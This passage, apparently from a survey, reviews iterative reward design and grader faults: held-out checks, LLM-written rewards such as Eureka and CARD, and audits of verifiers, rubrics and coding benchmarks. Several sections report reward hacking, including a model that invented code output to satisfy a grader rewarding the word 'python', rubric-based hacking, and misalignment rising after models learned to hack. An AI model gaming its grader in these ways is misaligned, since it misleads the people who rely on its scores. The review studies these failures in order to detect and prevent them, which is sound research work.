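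The same precaution applies to algorithms. Knox sketches a chart in which each revision of the reward improves the performance of the algorithm used for testing but not of other algorithms. A designer can draw this chart with real data by saving every version of the reward and training a held-out algorithm on each one at the end. If the designer then revises the reward based on the results, that algorithm has become part of the tuning, and the next check needs a different one.

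The designer should also log each revision and the reason for it, as an addition to the full problem description that Knox and colleagues recommend. An entry for the warehouse robot might read:

- **Observed:** the robot takes parcels down and puts them back.
- **Evidence:** removing this behaviour lowers the return from 8.2 to 4.0.
- **Change:** subtract 2 when a parcel leaves the shelf.
- **Type:** correction to the measurement.
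- **Tested on:** five new seeds and two held-out warehouse layouts.

If the only reason in an entry is that the agent did better, the change was probably tuning and belongs in the shaping function.

The evidence itself may be faulty. In the "Bird's-Eye View" experiments, an AI model judged video clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers discovered this only when they watched the clips themselves. *AI Finds A Way* recommends that new objectives "should remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation".

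### Searching for environments where the reward fails

Held-out environments are useful only if they include the situations in which the reward fails. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, developed a method that looks for informative environments and shows them to the designer during development. It extends inverse reward design by treating every revision, not just the first reward, as evidence about the reward the designer intended:

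P(w̃ | w*, M₁, …, Mₙ) ∝ exp(β · Σ R*(ξᵢ))

As in the original method, w̃ is the written list of weights, w* the intended list and β the designer's skill. M₁ to Mₙ are the environments the designer has considered so far, ξᵢ is the best trajectory in Mᵢ according to w̃, and R* is the return under w*. The method uses this formula to work out which values of w* are plausible, then looks for the environment M that would reduce the uncertainty most:

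f(M) = H(w*) − E[H(w* after the designer's answer for M)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and E is the average over the answers the designer might give. Suppose there are 500 equally plausible rewards. On one road, 250 make the car overtake and 250 make it brake, so an answer that rules out one group provides one bit of information. On another road, 495 make the car overtake, and the answer provides only about 0.08 bits on average. The method would therefore propose the first road.

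In each round, the designer writes a reward that works in the current environments. The method then updates a sample of 500 plausible rewards, calculates f for 64 randomly chosen environments, and proposes the environment with the highest f. The designer can write a single reward for all the environments so far or a separate one for the new environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) had introduced the use of separate rewards and a way to infer a common reward from them.

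He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane motorway with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six weighted components, and they had about 274,000 possible environments for development and 91,000 for testing. They compared the method with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most crowded ones. With simulated designers, the method led to better driving in the test environments than either alternative (p < 0.05). Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road where the current reward made the car crash.

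He and Dragan also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each method. Nobody knew the true reward in this study, so the researchers counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions and leaving the track. Rewards designed with the new method led to the fewest violations, though the paper shows the difference only in a chart. Some of the drives the experts rated worst broke none of the seven rules, such as one in which the car narrowly missed another, so a search for violations would have overlooked them.

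The main obstacle to wider use is computation. Each proposal requires finding the best trajectory for each of 500 rewards in each of 64 environments, which makes 32,000 planning problems. He and Dragan's planner solved about 158 per second in large batches, so a proposal took four minutes. If each problem instead required ten minutes of reinforcement learning, one proposal would take 222 days on a single machine. They leave open how to make the method efficient with reinforcement learning.

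The designer's preferences can also narrow down the weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) keeps every set of weights consistent with the designer's answers so far and uses further preference questions to shrink this region. If a reward is a weighted sum of features φ and the designer prefers run A to run B, the weights w must satisfy w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0. Each answer can therefore rule out some weights without any training.

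A proposed drive may also show the designer that a feature is missing. He and Dragan's method lets the designer add it, but must then reconsider all the earlier rewards with the new feature included. The method also can't propose a situation the simulator doesn't contain. The other cars in their simulator always drive at a constant speed, so the designer would never see what the reward makes the car do when the driver ahead brakes.

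## Can a language model carry out the iterations?

A language model can write a reward function as code, read a summary of the resulting training and rewrite the code. The designer still has to describe the task and decide how to judge the trained agents, but no longer chooses the reward's components or weights. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eureka* that this can work across many simulated robot tasks, and many later systems build on theirs.

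### One round of Eureka

Eureka runs the loop of iterative reward design with the language model GPT-4 as the designer:

1. The program sends GPT-4 a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define the states and actions. It leaves out any existing reward.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently. Each returns its components as well as the total.
3. The program trains a policy on each reward and computes its task score, such as the share of attempts that succeed.
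4. It keeps the reward with the best score and lists how the score and each component changed during training.
5. GPT-4 receives that reward and the list, and writes 16 revised versions.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, which means training up to 400 policies. They include the component values because a score alone doesn't show why a reward failed, and because the same reward can work with one algorithm and fail with another. Eureka makes use of this dependence on the algorithm, which Booth and colleagues treated as a danger, by fitting the reward to the algorithm being used.

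*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows a real round of Eureka on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. All eight candidate rewards ran without errors. After a million steps of training on each, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. The program kept the best reward and reported how its components for reaching, pressing and centring had changed, and the model revised it. Only one policy was trained on each reward, so luck may explain part of the gap, but a designer who asked for a single draft could have got a useless one.

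Ma and colleagues report that Eureka beat the benchmarks' hand-written rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% apparently includes ties, since they count 24 tasks in their detailed results on which Eureka did better or about as well. They kept algorithm settings that suited the hand-written rewards, which makes the result more impressive. However, Eureka selected its rewards using the same score that decided the comparison.

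### Faults in the code

A good score does not guarantee that each component does what its name suggests. Ma and colleagues print a reward for a robot hand that turns an object, with GPT-4's edits marked. The first version adds the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so it pays the hand for keeping its fingers away. An edit corrects this. Another edit adds a penalty for high rotation speed ω:

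penalty = exp(−5(ω − 0.5)) if ω > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The total reward subtracts 0.2 times this penalty. The deduction jumps from 0 to 0.2 at ω = 0.5, then shrinks to 0.016 at ω = 1 and 0.001 at ω = 1.5, so an agent can avoid almost all of it by spinning faster. A plot of the penalty against ω would show that it slopes the wrong way, but Eureka's loop doesn't include this check. The edits, which Ma and colleagues present as improvements, may well have raised the score despite this flaw.

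### Rejecting rewards before training

Most of the computation in a search goes into training policies on bad rewards. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, describe CARD, a system that writes one reward per round and tests it on stored runs before training. CARD always trains on the first reward, because there are no stored runs yet. After that, it computes the average reward per step that each new candidate would give to every earlier success and failure. Under the strict definition, a reward passes if the lowest average among the successes is above the highest among the failures. In practice, CARD accepts a reward if it gets more than 80% of this order right. Otherwise, it skips training and shows the language model where the order was wrong.

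On a door-unlocking task, the model's first revision of the reward had no effect. After feedback on how the reward ranked successes and failures, the model added a large reward for completing the task and removed a useless component, and the success rate rose significantly. Across 12 robot-arm tasks, CARD matched or beat expert rewards on ten. It used about 14,000 tokens (units of text a language model processes) per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka.

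CARD's test resembles the check on preference order by Knox and colleagues, except that it compares average reward per step instead of returns. Sun and colleagues chose averages because runs often end at success, so failed runs last longer and can collect more reward. But the learning algorithm maximises the total, so a reward is faulty if a long failure collects more of it than a short success. The reward that encouraged an agent to hover beside its goal would pass CARD's test even though hovering has a far higher return, because the direct run averages 1.29 per step and the hovering run about 0.9. Comparing the totals as well would take almost no extra computation.

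A test can also be too easy to pass. During development, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checked whether each candidate gave a scripted expert more reward than a random policy. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates, so the paper dropped it.

More revisions don't always help. When Sun and colleagues allowed a third revision, performance fell considerably on two of nine tasks. They suspect that once a reward is good, the model's further edits mostly introduce unwanted changes.

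### Scores, people and judges

The systems differ most in how they decide which reward is better.

| System | Rewards per round | What ranks them | What the model reads before revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 16 | The task score | Component values during training |
| CARD | 1 | Nothing, apart from the test before training | Training curves and sample runs, or pairs in the wrong order |
| REvolve | 16 | People who compare videos | Their comments |
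| RDA | 4 or 8 | A model that looks at images of the runs | A written diagnosis of each subtask |

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) objects to Eureka's reliance on a score, arguing that anyone who could write a good score for a task such as driving could just as easily write a good reward. That is too strong for a task like pressing a button, where success is easy to define but hard to learn from, so the language model only has to solve the problem of shaping. The objection is sound for driving, and one of the paper's own results supports it. In heavy traffic, the car trained with the paper's best reward lasted 135 steps per run on average, while a human driver completed all 1,000, yet the hand-written score gave the car 0.68 and the human 0.75.

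REvolve therefore asks people to compare videos. In each of seven generations, ten evaluators each judge 20 pairs and mark what they liked or disliked. The Elo system, which rates chess players from their wins and losses, turns these choices into a score for every reward. GPT-4 then either changes one component of a reward or combines components from two rewards. REvolve keeps several groups of rewards instead of a single winner, because a weaker reward may contain a useful part.

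A new group of evaluators then compared the finished driving policies. The human driver got a rating of 1586, REvolve 1575 and an expert's reward 1397. The 178-point gap between REvolve and the expert's reward means REvolve should win about 74% of comparisons between the two. Each task was run with only two random seeds, since each generation took about 50 hours on 16 processors.

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Their system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to split an instruction into subtasks, write the rewards and judge pictures from each run. In one example, a humanoid was supposed to push a package with both hands but leaned on it with its torso. GPT-5 gave the hand-contact subtask 0.5 out of 1 and described the leaning. It then multiplied the reward for moving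 the package by the weaker hand's contact score, so that pushing with the torso earned almost nothing. A success rate could not have revealed this fault, because it doesn't show how the humanoid pushes.

The judge can describe a fault without tracing it to the reward. In the same run, the package stopped near the target. From step 312 until the run ended at step 499, the humanoid stayed crouched against it, collecting reward for being close, and never received the bonus for success. This looks like hovering, though poor control could also explain it. The judge noted the missing bonus, but the revision dealt only with the hands. Comparing this run's return with that of a completed delivery would have shown whether the reward favoured stopping short.

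On four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following the instructions and Eureka scored 0.47, though Eureka succeeded slightly more often. To reduce bias, Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to give these instruction-following scores instead of the model inside RDA, but both models may miss the same things in a video. RDA also depends on people more than it seems to, because the code that GPT-5 reads includes the benchmark's definition of success.

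### Six methods under equal conditions

Each of these systems did well in its creators' own tests, but those tests used different models, algorithms and budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* puts the systems into a common framework, the Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design (BIRD). BIRD represents each method as a list of settings, so methods that share a step also share its code. It covers 14 published methods, including the exhaustive search by Singh and colleagues and a 2026 system, LIMEN, which designs what the agent observes as well as its reward.

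The researchers compared six reward-search methods: Eureka, CARD, REvolve, RDA, RF-Agent (which searches a tree of rewards), and R* (which recombines reward components and adjusts their numbers). They used 21 tasks from four benchmarks: robot arms in Meta-World, simple simulated bodies in MuJoCo, robots that help a patient in Assistax, and humanoids in HumanoidBench. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four.

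REvolve performed best on every benchmark except HumanoidBench, where RDA beat it. This was REvolve's automated version, which ranks rewards by the benchmark's numbers, so the result doesn't measure the value of human feedback. None of the other methods consistently beat another. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than expected from its tenfold smaller training budget.

It is also unclear how much the iterations contribute. In a separate experiment on the ten Meta-World tasks, the researchers had Eureka write 16 candidate rewards and varied the number of rounds it split them into. On seven tasks the number of rounds made no clear difference, so 16 independent drafts did about as well as repeated revision. On the other three, a single round did worst. Feedback therefore seems to help mainly on hard tasks. The researchers suggest that later rounds help less because most revisions only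 adjust the weights of existing components.

Revision also did not bring the rewards closer to the reference rewards, as measured by EPIC. Over five rounds on Meta-World, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in ten. The policies still improved, which fits the argument by Singh and colleagues that the best reward for a learner need not resemble the measure its designer cares about. A reference reward is only one designer's attempt, so distance from it is not evidence of misalignment.

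### Intuitions about the procedure

A designer who hands the rewards over to a language model still has to design the search. The *Bird's-Eye View* researchers tested 30 choices that such a designer might make, switching each one on in Eureka, RDA and CARD where it applied. Four clearly helped:

- judging the policy from the point in training where its return under its own reward was highest, instead of the final policy
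- giving the model a summary of the feedback
- ranking rewards by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of the conversation

Ranking by task success is the least surprising, because success was also the outcome on most of the tasks. With 30 tests, one could appear to succeed by luck.

Several choices that sound sensible had no clear benefit, such as giving the model tips on reward design, the simulator's source code or feedback on each component. The last two are central to Eureka. Five of the 30 choices were the researchers' own ideas, and only the first in the list above clearly helped. Another, starting with many candidates and testing fewer in later rounds, made almost no difference when they compared schedules with the same total of 80 candidates.

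Experts' intuitions about the search thus seem unreliable, much as Booth and colleagues found for intuitions about rewards. The evidence is weaker for the search, because nobody recorded predictions in advance and nine tasks are too few to rule out small benefits.

The researchers then built a method by testing changes to RDA instead of trusting their judgement. The result, ERA-U, makes five additions:

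- The model describes its design idea before it writes the code.
- The judge looks at the policy from the best point in training.
- It gives a score on a continuous scale.
- It receives state variables as well as pictures.
- A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher.

ERA-S differs from ERA-U only in ranking candidates by the reference reward, or by the success flag on Meta-World, instead of the judge's score. ERA-S ranked first overall and ERA-U second, and excluding the tasks used in development did not change this order. ERA-U beat every earlier method that uses the benchmark score, even though it never uses that score itself. But its lead over REvolve was too small to be certain, and an earlier method had the best average on seven of the 20 tasks that separated the methods.

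It is hard to tell which of ERA-U's additions mattered. ERA-U beat RDA by 0.21 in success rate on the four development tasks. An earlier configuration, which already included the written design idea, led by only 0.01. The researchers then made three changes at once to produce ERA-U: they judged runs by their best point in training, no longer cut runs short, and roughly tripled the amount of training. The comparison with RDA is still fair because RDA also had the full budget.

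### What the high-scoring policies do

All of these rankings use the benchmark's scores. To check whether the scores reflect good behaviour, two of the *Bird's-Eye View* researchers rated 257 clips without knowing which method had produced them. They judged whether the agent had completed the task and, except on MuJoCo, its "naturalness", meaning whether it had completed the task in the way they expected. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

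| Benchmark | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The low correlations have different causes. On HumanoidBench, the reference reward is high for upright forward motion that the raters did not consider walking. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the available reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The reward is the cause, since the hopping and rocking scripts scored about as well.

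On Assistax, the raters were often more generous than the benchmark because they couldn't see whether the tool was touching the patient properly. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the reference reward while pressing on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. A person watching a video might not notice this, but a force reading would show it.

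The study has only two raters, both authors who knew its purpose. They agreed fairly well on completion (a correlation of 0.83 on the 24 clips both rated) but less well on naturalness (0.54 on 17 clips). The HumanoidBench figures come from only two tasks, walking and crawling. An odd gait may also be acceptable if the designer only wants speed. The force on the patient's arm is still unacceptable, and its measurement does not depend on subjective ratings.

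### Which errors does automation remove?

Automation reduces the damage from a bad draft. The experts Booth and colleagues watched tried about four rewards each, while a BIRD search trains policies on 40 and can discard the failures. This is an advantage where success is easy to define and measure, as on Meta-World, because the designer can keep the plain definition of success as the score and let the model find a dense reward that an agent can learn from.

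The search does not correct the score, though, and a wider search will find more ways to exploit it, much as the larger agents in experiments by Pan and colleagues exploited their proxies. *Bird's-Eye View* predicts that stronger methods will widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour, but does not test this. It also reports that some of its task descriptions were inaccurate, and a language model would have followed those faithfully.

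Replacing the score with a judge creates a different weakness. Measured against the benchmark scores, Claude Opus 5's ratings of completion were about as accurate as the human raters' on poor policies, but its average error on high-scoring ones was about 0.42, nearly twice theirs. The judge is therefore least reliable at the end of a search, when it has to choose between good policies. Giving it state variables, as ERA-U does, is a sensible response, but neither ERA method consistently achieved success and naturalness on Assistax or HumanoidBench.

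Automation therefore moves much of the human error into the score, the task description and the judge's instructions. A designer can check these before the search starts by scoring a few scripted runs, including a harmful success and a failure that looks good. Holding back a second measure and applying it only to the winner also helps. Assistax already has such a measure, a reward based on human preferences, and the policy that pressed on the patient's arm scored poorly on it.

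## How are these checks applied to rewards for language models?

Scoring a few known cases before training also works when the agent is a language model. Its reward usually comes from a grader, which scores the model's output and can be a test suite, an answer key, a rubric or another model. Research papers often call the grader a verifier.

### How a grader supplies the reward

In a common training method, the language model writes several answers to one question and the grader gives each answer a number. The algorithm then makes answers like those that beat the group's average more likely. The kind of grader depends on the task:

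- For maths, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key.
- For code, the grader runs unit tests on the program that the model wrote.
- For open-ended questions, a second language model acts as a judge, often with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria.

*Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) describes a model that reads a military press release and fills in fields such as the date and the province. Its reward is the share of fields that match the answer key, or 0 if the output has the wrong format. Even this grader is sometimes wrong. In 197 of 4,822 items, the key spells the Afghan province of Paktia "paktya", so a model that uses the normal spelling loses credit.

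A designer can't check a language model's reward by varying a few state variables, because the state is the whole text so far. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and no natural axis to plot them along. The size of a change to the text also doesn't determine how much the quality changes. Changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong, while adding 300 words may leave it just as correct.

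### Plotting scores against properties of answers

A designer can plot an answer's score against something measurable about the answer, such as its length, its format or the number of tests it passes. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a scatter plot of score against length for reward models, which learn from preference data to score answers. The plot also shows the average score for each range of lengths.

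A slope in that plot isn't necessarily a fault, because longer answers may also be better. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

To see the bias, the designer has to hold the true quality fixed and vary only the property.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested reward models for length bias using school maths questions. For each question they generated a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length (both under 200 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer, about 477 words long. A reward model with no length bias would rank the short and long correct answers above the incorrect one equally often. All five models they tested showed a length bias. An older one favoured long answers. Several newer ones,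 whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised length so heavily that short incorrect answers sometimes beat long correct ones. They also found that adding a phrase of doubt to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

Plots can also reveal jumps in a grader's error rate. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four maths graders on answers that were off by one, and plotted how often they accepted these against the size of the right answer. Three graders accepted none of them. The fourth rejected them all when the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted them all from 10,000 upwards, because it allows a relative error of 0.01% and an error of one falls within that limit once the right answer reaches 10,000. Its overall error rate of 16% does not show this cause.

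For code, suppose six of a task's ten tests check whether the program rejects invalid input. A program that rejects every input is useless but passes those six tests, so a reward equal to the share of tests passed gives it 0.6. If the designer plots the scores of several useless programs, this one will stand out.

After correcting a bias found in one plot, it is worth redrawing all of them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that reward models rely on several correlated biases, so removing one can push the optimisation towards another.

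### Testing a grader before training

A designer can also run the grader on answers whose correct verdict is already known.

| Test answer | Right verdict | Fault found in real graders |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but in an unusual form | Accept | Rejects an answer because it ends in a full stop |
| Wrong, but close | Reject | Accepts 10,001 for 10,000 |
| Empty or nearly empty | Reject | Accepts a lone punctuation mark |
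| Plausible opening, no solution | Reject | Accepts a generic first sentence |

Xin produced correct answers automatically by rewriting answer keys in ways that can't change their meaning, so any rejection is an error and nobody has to check it by hand. The four graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and two settings of the same software library disagreed on half of them. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under that library's default setting. When the artificial answer keys were excluded, the range was 57.5% to 88.3% and a different grader had the highest acceptance rate.

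Xin also counts crashes separately from rejections. Otherwise a grader that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to have rejected them all correctly.

Checking a reward with empty and plausible answers matters most when a judge assigns it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of grader errors. In one study, Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and generic opening phrases 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time. Answer matchers more often err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle.

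The designer should report false acceptances and false rejections separately. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports counts from a small audit in which one of its authors judged 177 answers from trained models and compared those judgments with the grader's verdicts.

| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 99 | 2 | 101 |
| Rejected | 2 | 74 | 76 |
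| Total | 101 | 76 | 177 |

The false-acceptance rate is the share of invalid answers that the grader accepted, 2/76 or 2.6%. The false-rejection rate is the share of valid answers that it rejected, 2/101 or 2.0%. The paper gives a "false-accept rate" of 2.0%, but that is the share of accepted answers that were invalid. This figure is close to the false-acceptance rate here, but the two can differ greatly elsewhere, so a report should state the denominator. With only 76 invalid answers, the true false-acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%.

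Both rates depend on how the auditor chose the sample. Suppose the grader in practice rejects 900 of every 1,000 answers. At the rates in the table, about 24 of those 900 are valid, as are about 98 of the 100 it accepts. The grader then wrongly rejects 24 of 122 valid answers, or about 19%, instead of 2%.

### How often experts write faulty tests

Two audits by OpenAI suggest that such checks are still needed after careful human review. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, in which a model has to repair the code so that it passes hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

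OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that it didn't ask for. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower, because the audit covered only problems that models often failed. If the other 362 problems have no serious faults, the rate is about 16%.

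OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of all 731), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's headline figure of about 30% is therefore an estimate that excludes any faults in tasks the filter passed.

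A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The engineers' figure is higher partly because it includes tasks that are too easy. For 9.4% of the benchmark, their main complaint was that the tests let incomplete repairs pass. Without these tasks, their figure falls to about 25%, close to the top of the post's range.

Both benchmarks evaluate models, so the audits don't measure how often training graders are wrong. But training graders that use tests from old code changes will probably have the same faults, because programmers wrote each of those tests to check one particular change.

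### What grader errors do to training

Random errors mostly slow learning down. Let a be the false-acceptance rate and b the false-rejection rate. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is what the algorithm learns from:

J = 1 − a − b

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives this factor on the assumption that the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. For the grader with 177 audited answers, J is about 0.95. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below 0 it is higher on average for wrong answers.

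Training can work even when many rewards are randomly wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which one model reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. A different model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimals, building one kind of error into the grader at a time.

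| Error built into the grader | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

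The two words had different effects because they led to different behaviour. A model can put "Certainly" in front of a normal solution. To get "python" into its answers, the model began writing code and inventing its output instead of doing the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues found that performance could collapse even when the false-acceptance rate was very low at the start. Counting false acceptances before training can therefore miss the most important error. Random samples of answers miss rare triggers, just as random samples of states miss rare faults, so the designer should also write empty and plausible answers to test the reward.

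Not every false acceptance does this much harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on a programming data set's original tests, about three per task, with training on about 100 stricter tests per task. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8 points but made almost no difference to accuracy on held-out problems. The wrong programs that passed did not become more common over 800 steps, so the model had apparently not learned to exploit the gaps. They also located the weak tests before training, by sampling programs from the untrained model and looking for those that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the wrongly awarded reward.

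Most of the evidence comes from the Qwen family of models, used in 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model. One of these studies found that random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the result makes a rising benchmark score weak evidence that a grader works.

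Hacking a grader may also change a model's behaviour outside the task. In experiments for *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment scores rose clearly once a model began to hack its reward, but not in runs that never learned to hack. When the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, models that hacked scored about the same as models that didn't. So the effect on behaviour outside the task seems to depend partly on how the training presents hacking.

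### What rubrics leave out

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained a model on medical and science questions, using a weak judge in some runs and a strong one in others. Every 25 steps, they had three stronger models check the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit.

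In the medical run with the weak judge, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical errors were giving full credit to an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion and crediting a claim that the answer only implied. Before training, the weak judge had wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria, but no one could have predicted from that figure alone how the errors would grow.

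A stronger judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. After training with the strong judge, the three checking models, when given the rubric, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

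Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' weighting is a reason. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or things it should avoid. Their evidence for this explanation is only a correlation. They also ran each setting only once, and the checking models may miss the same problems as the judges.

### Which checks carry over

| Check | Carries over? | Version for language models |
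|---|---|---|
| Preference order | Well | Score pairs of answers where everybody agrees which is better |
| Missing attributes | Well | List what matters, including what to avoid, and mark what measures it |
| Learnable loopholes | Well | Edit a suspicious feature out of a trained model's answer and score it again |
| Full description | Well | Record the grader's version and settings |
| Indifference point | Sometimes | Compare a guess with declining to answer |
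| Plots over state variables | Poorly | Plot properties of answers instead |
| Effect of discounting | Rarely needed | Check it only if rewards arrive at several steps |

The test for loopholes needs a trained model, as it did for driving. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained with a reward model that scores each step of its reasoning. When researchers rephrased its answers, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, so much of the gain had come from wording.

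Checking whether a reward matches our preference order takes more examples for language models than it did for cars. A few drives could reveal a flaw in the driving reward because the same formula applied to every drive, but a judge that ranks two answers correctly on one question may fail on the next.

The indifference point is useful when a model may leave a field blank. If a right value earns 1 and a wrong or missing one earns 0, guessing is never worse than leaving a blank, however unlikely the guess is to be right. If a wrong value earns −3 and a blank still earns 0, guessing is better on average only when the model is right more than 75% of the time. The reward can also favor blanks too much. According to the post that describes the press-release grader, Shopify found that its Sidekick model explained why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks.

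Most answers get one reward at the end, so rewards can't build up over time as they did for the agent that kept drinking. The problem can return if a grader scores every step of the reasoning and the algorithm adds up the scores, because extra steps may then increase the total reward.

### Revising a grader during training

A fixed grader can become less accurate during training because the model's answers change. Gupta and Joshi cite a study, done without reinforcement learning, in which a judge with no answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong models. They recommend measuring the grader's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

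Knox's plot of two returns can show when a reward needs revising, with a stronger judge's score used in place of the true return. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), scores from the training judge and a stronger judge rose together at first and then diverged. The paper proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model never has a fixed target. This narrowed the gap and raised the stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubric before training starts.

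Most published methods for revising a grader come from experiments, and accounts of commercial training give less detail. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* lists three hacks that Shopify reported, including using a catch-all customer tag instead of the correct field, but its author can only guess that Shopify found them through automated tests and by reading the data.

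During training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected answers to a second, small model. They use the share it accepts to estimate the false-rejection rate, then use that estimate to correct the training updates. This correction helps only with correct answers that the grader rejects. For open-ended tasks, Mahmoud and colleagues mention other groups that update rubrics during training by comparing pairs of answers, or add criteria that penalise attempts to fool the judge.

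Such repairs can be incomplete. In one experiment in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, researchers retrained a judge on the tricks that had fooled it. The average number of false acceptances during training fell from 655 to 42, and the eight collapses that false acceptances had caused no longer occurred. A new search then found other tricks that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time.
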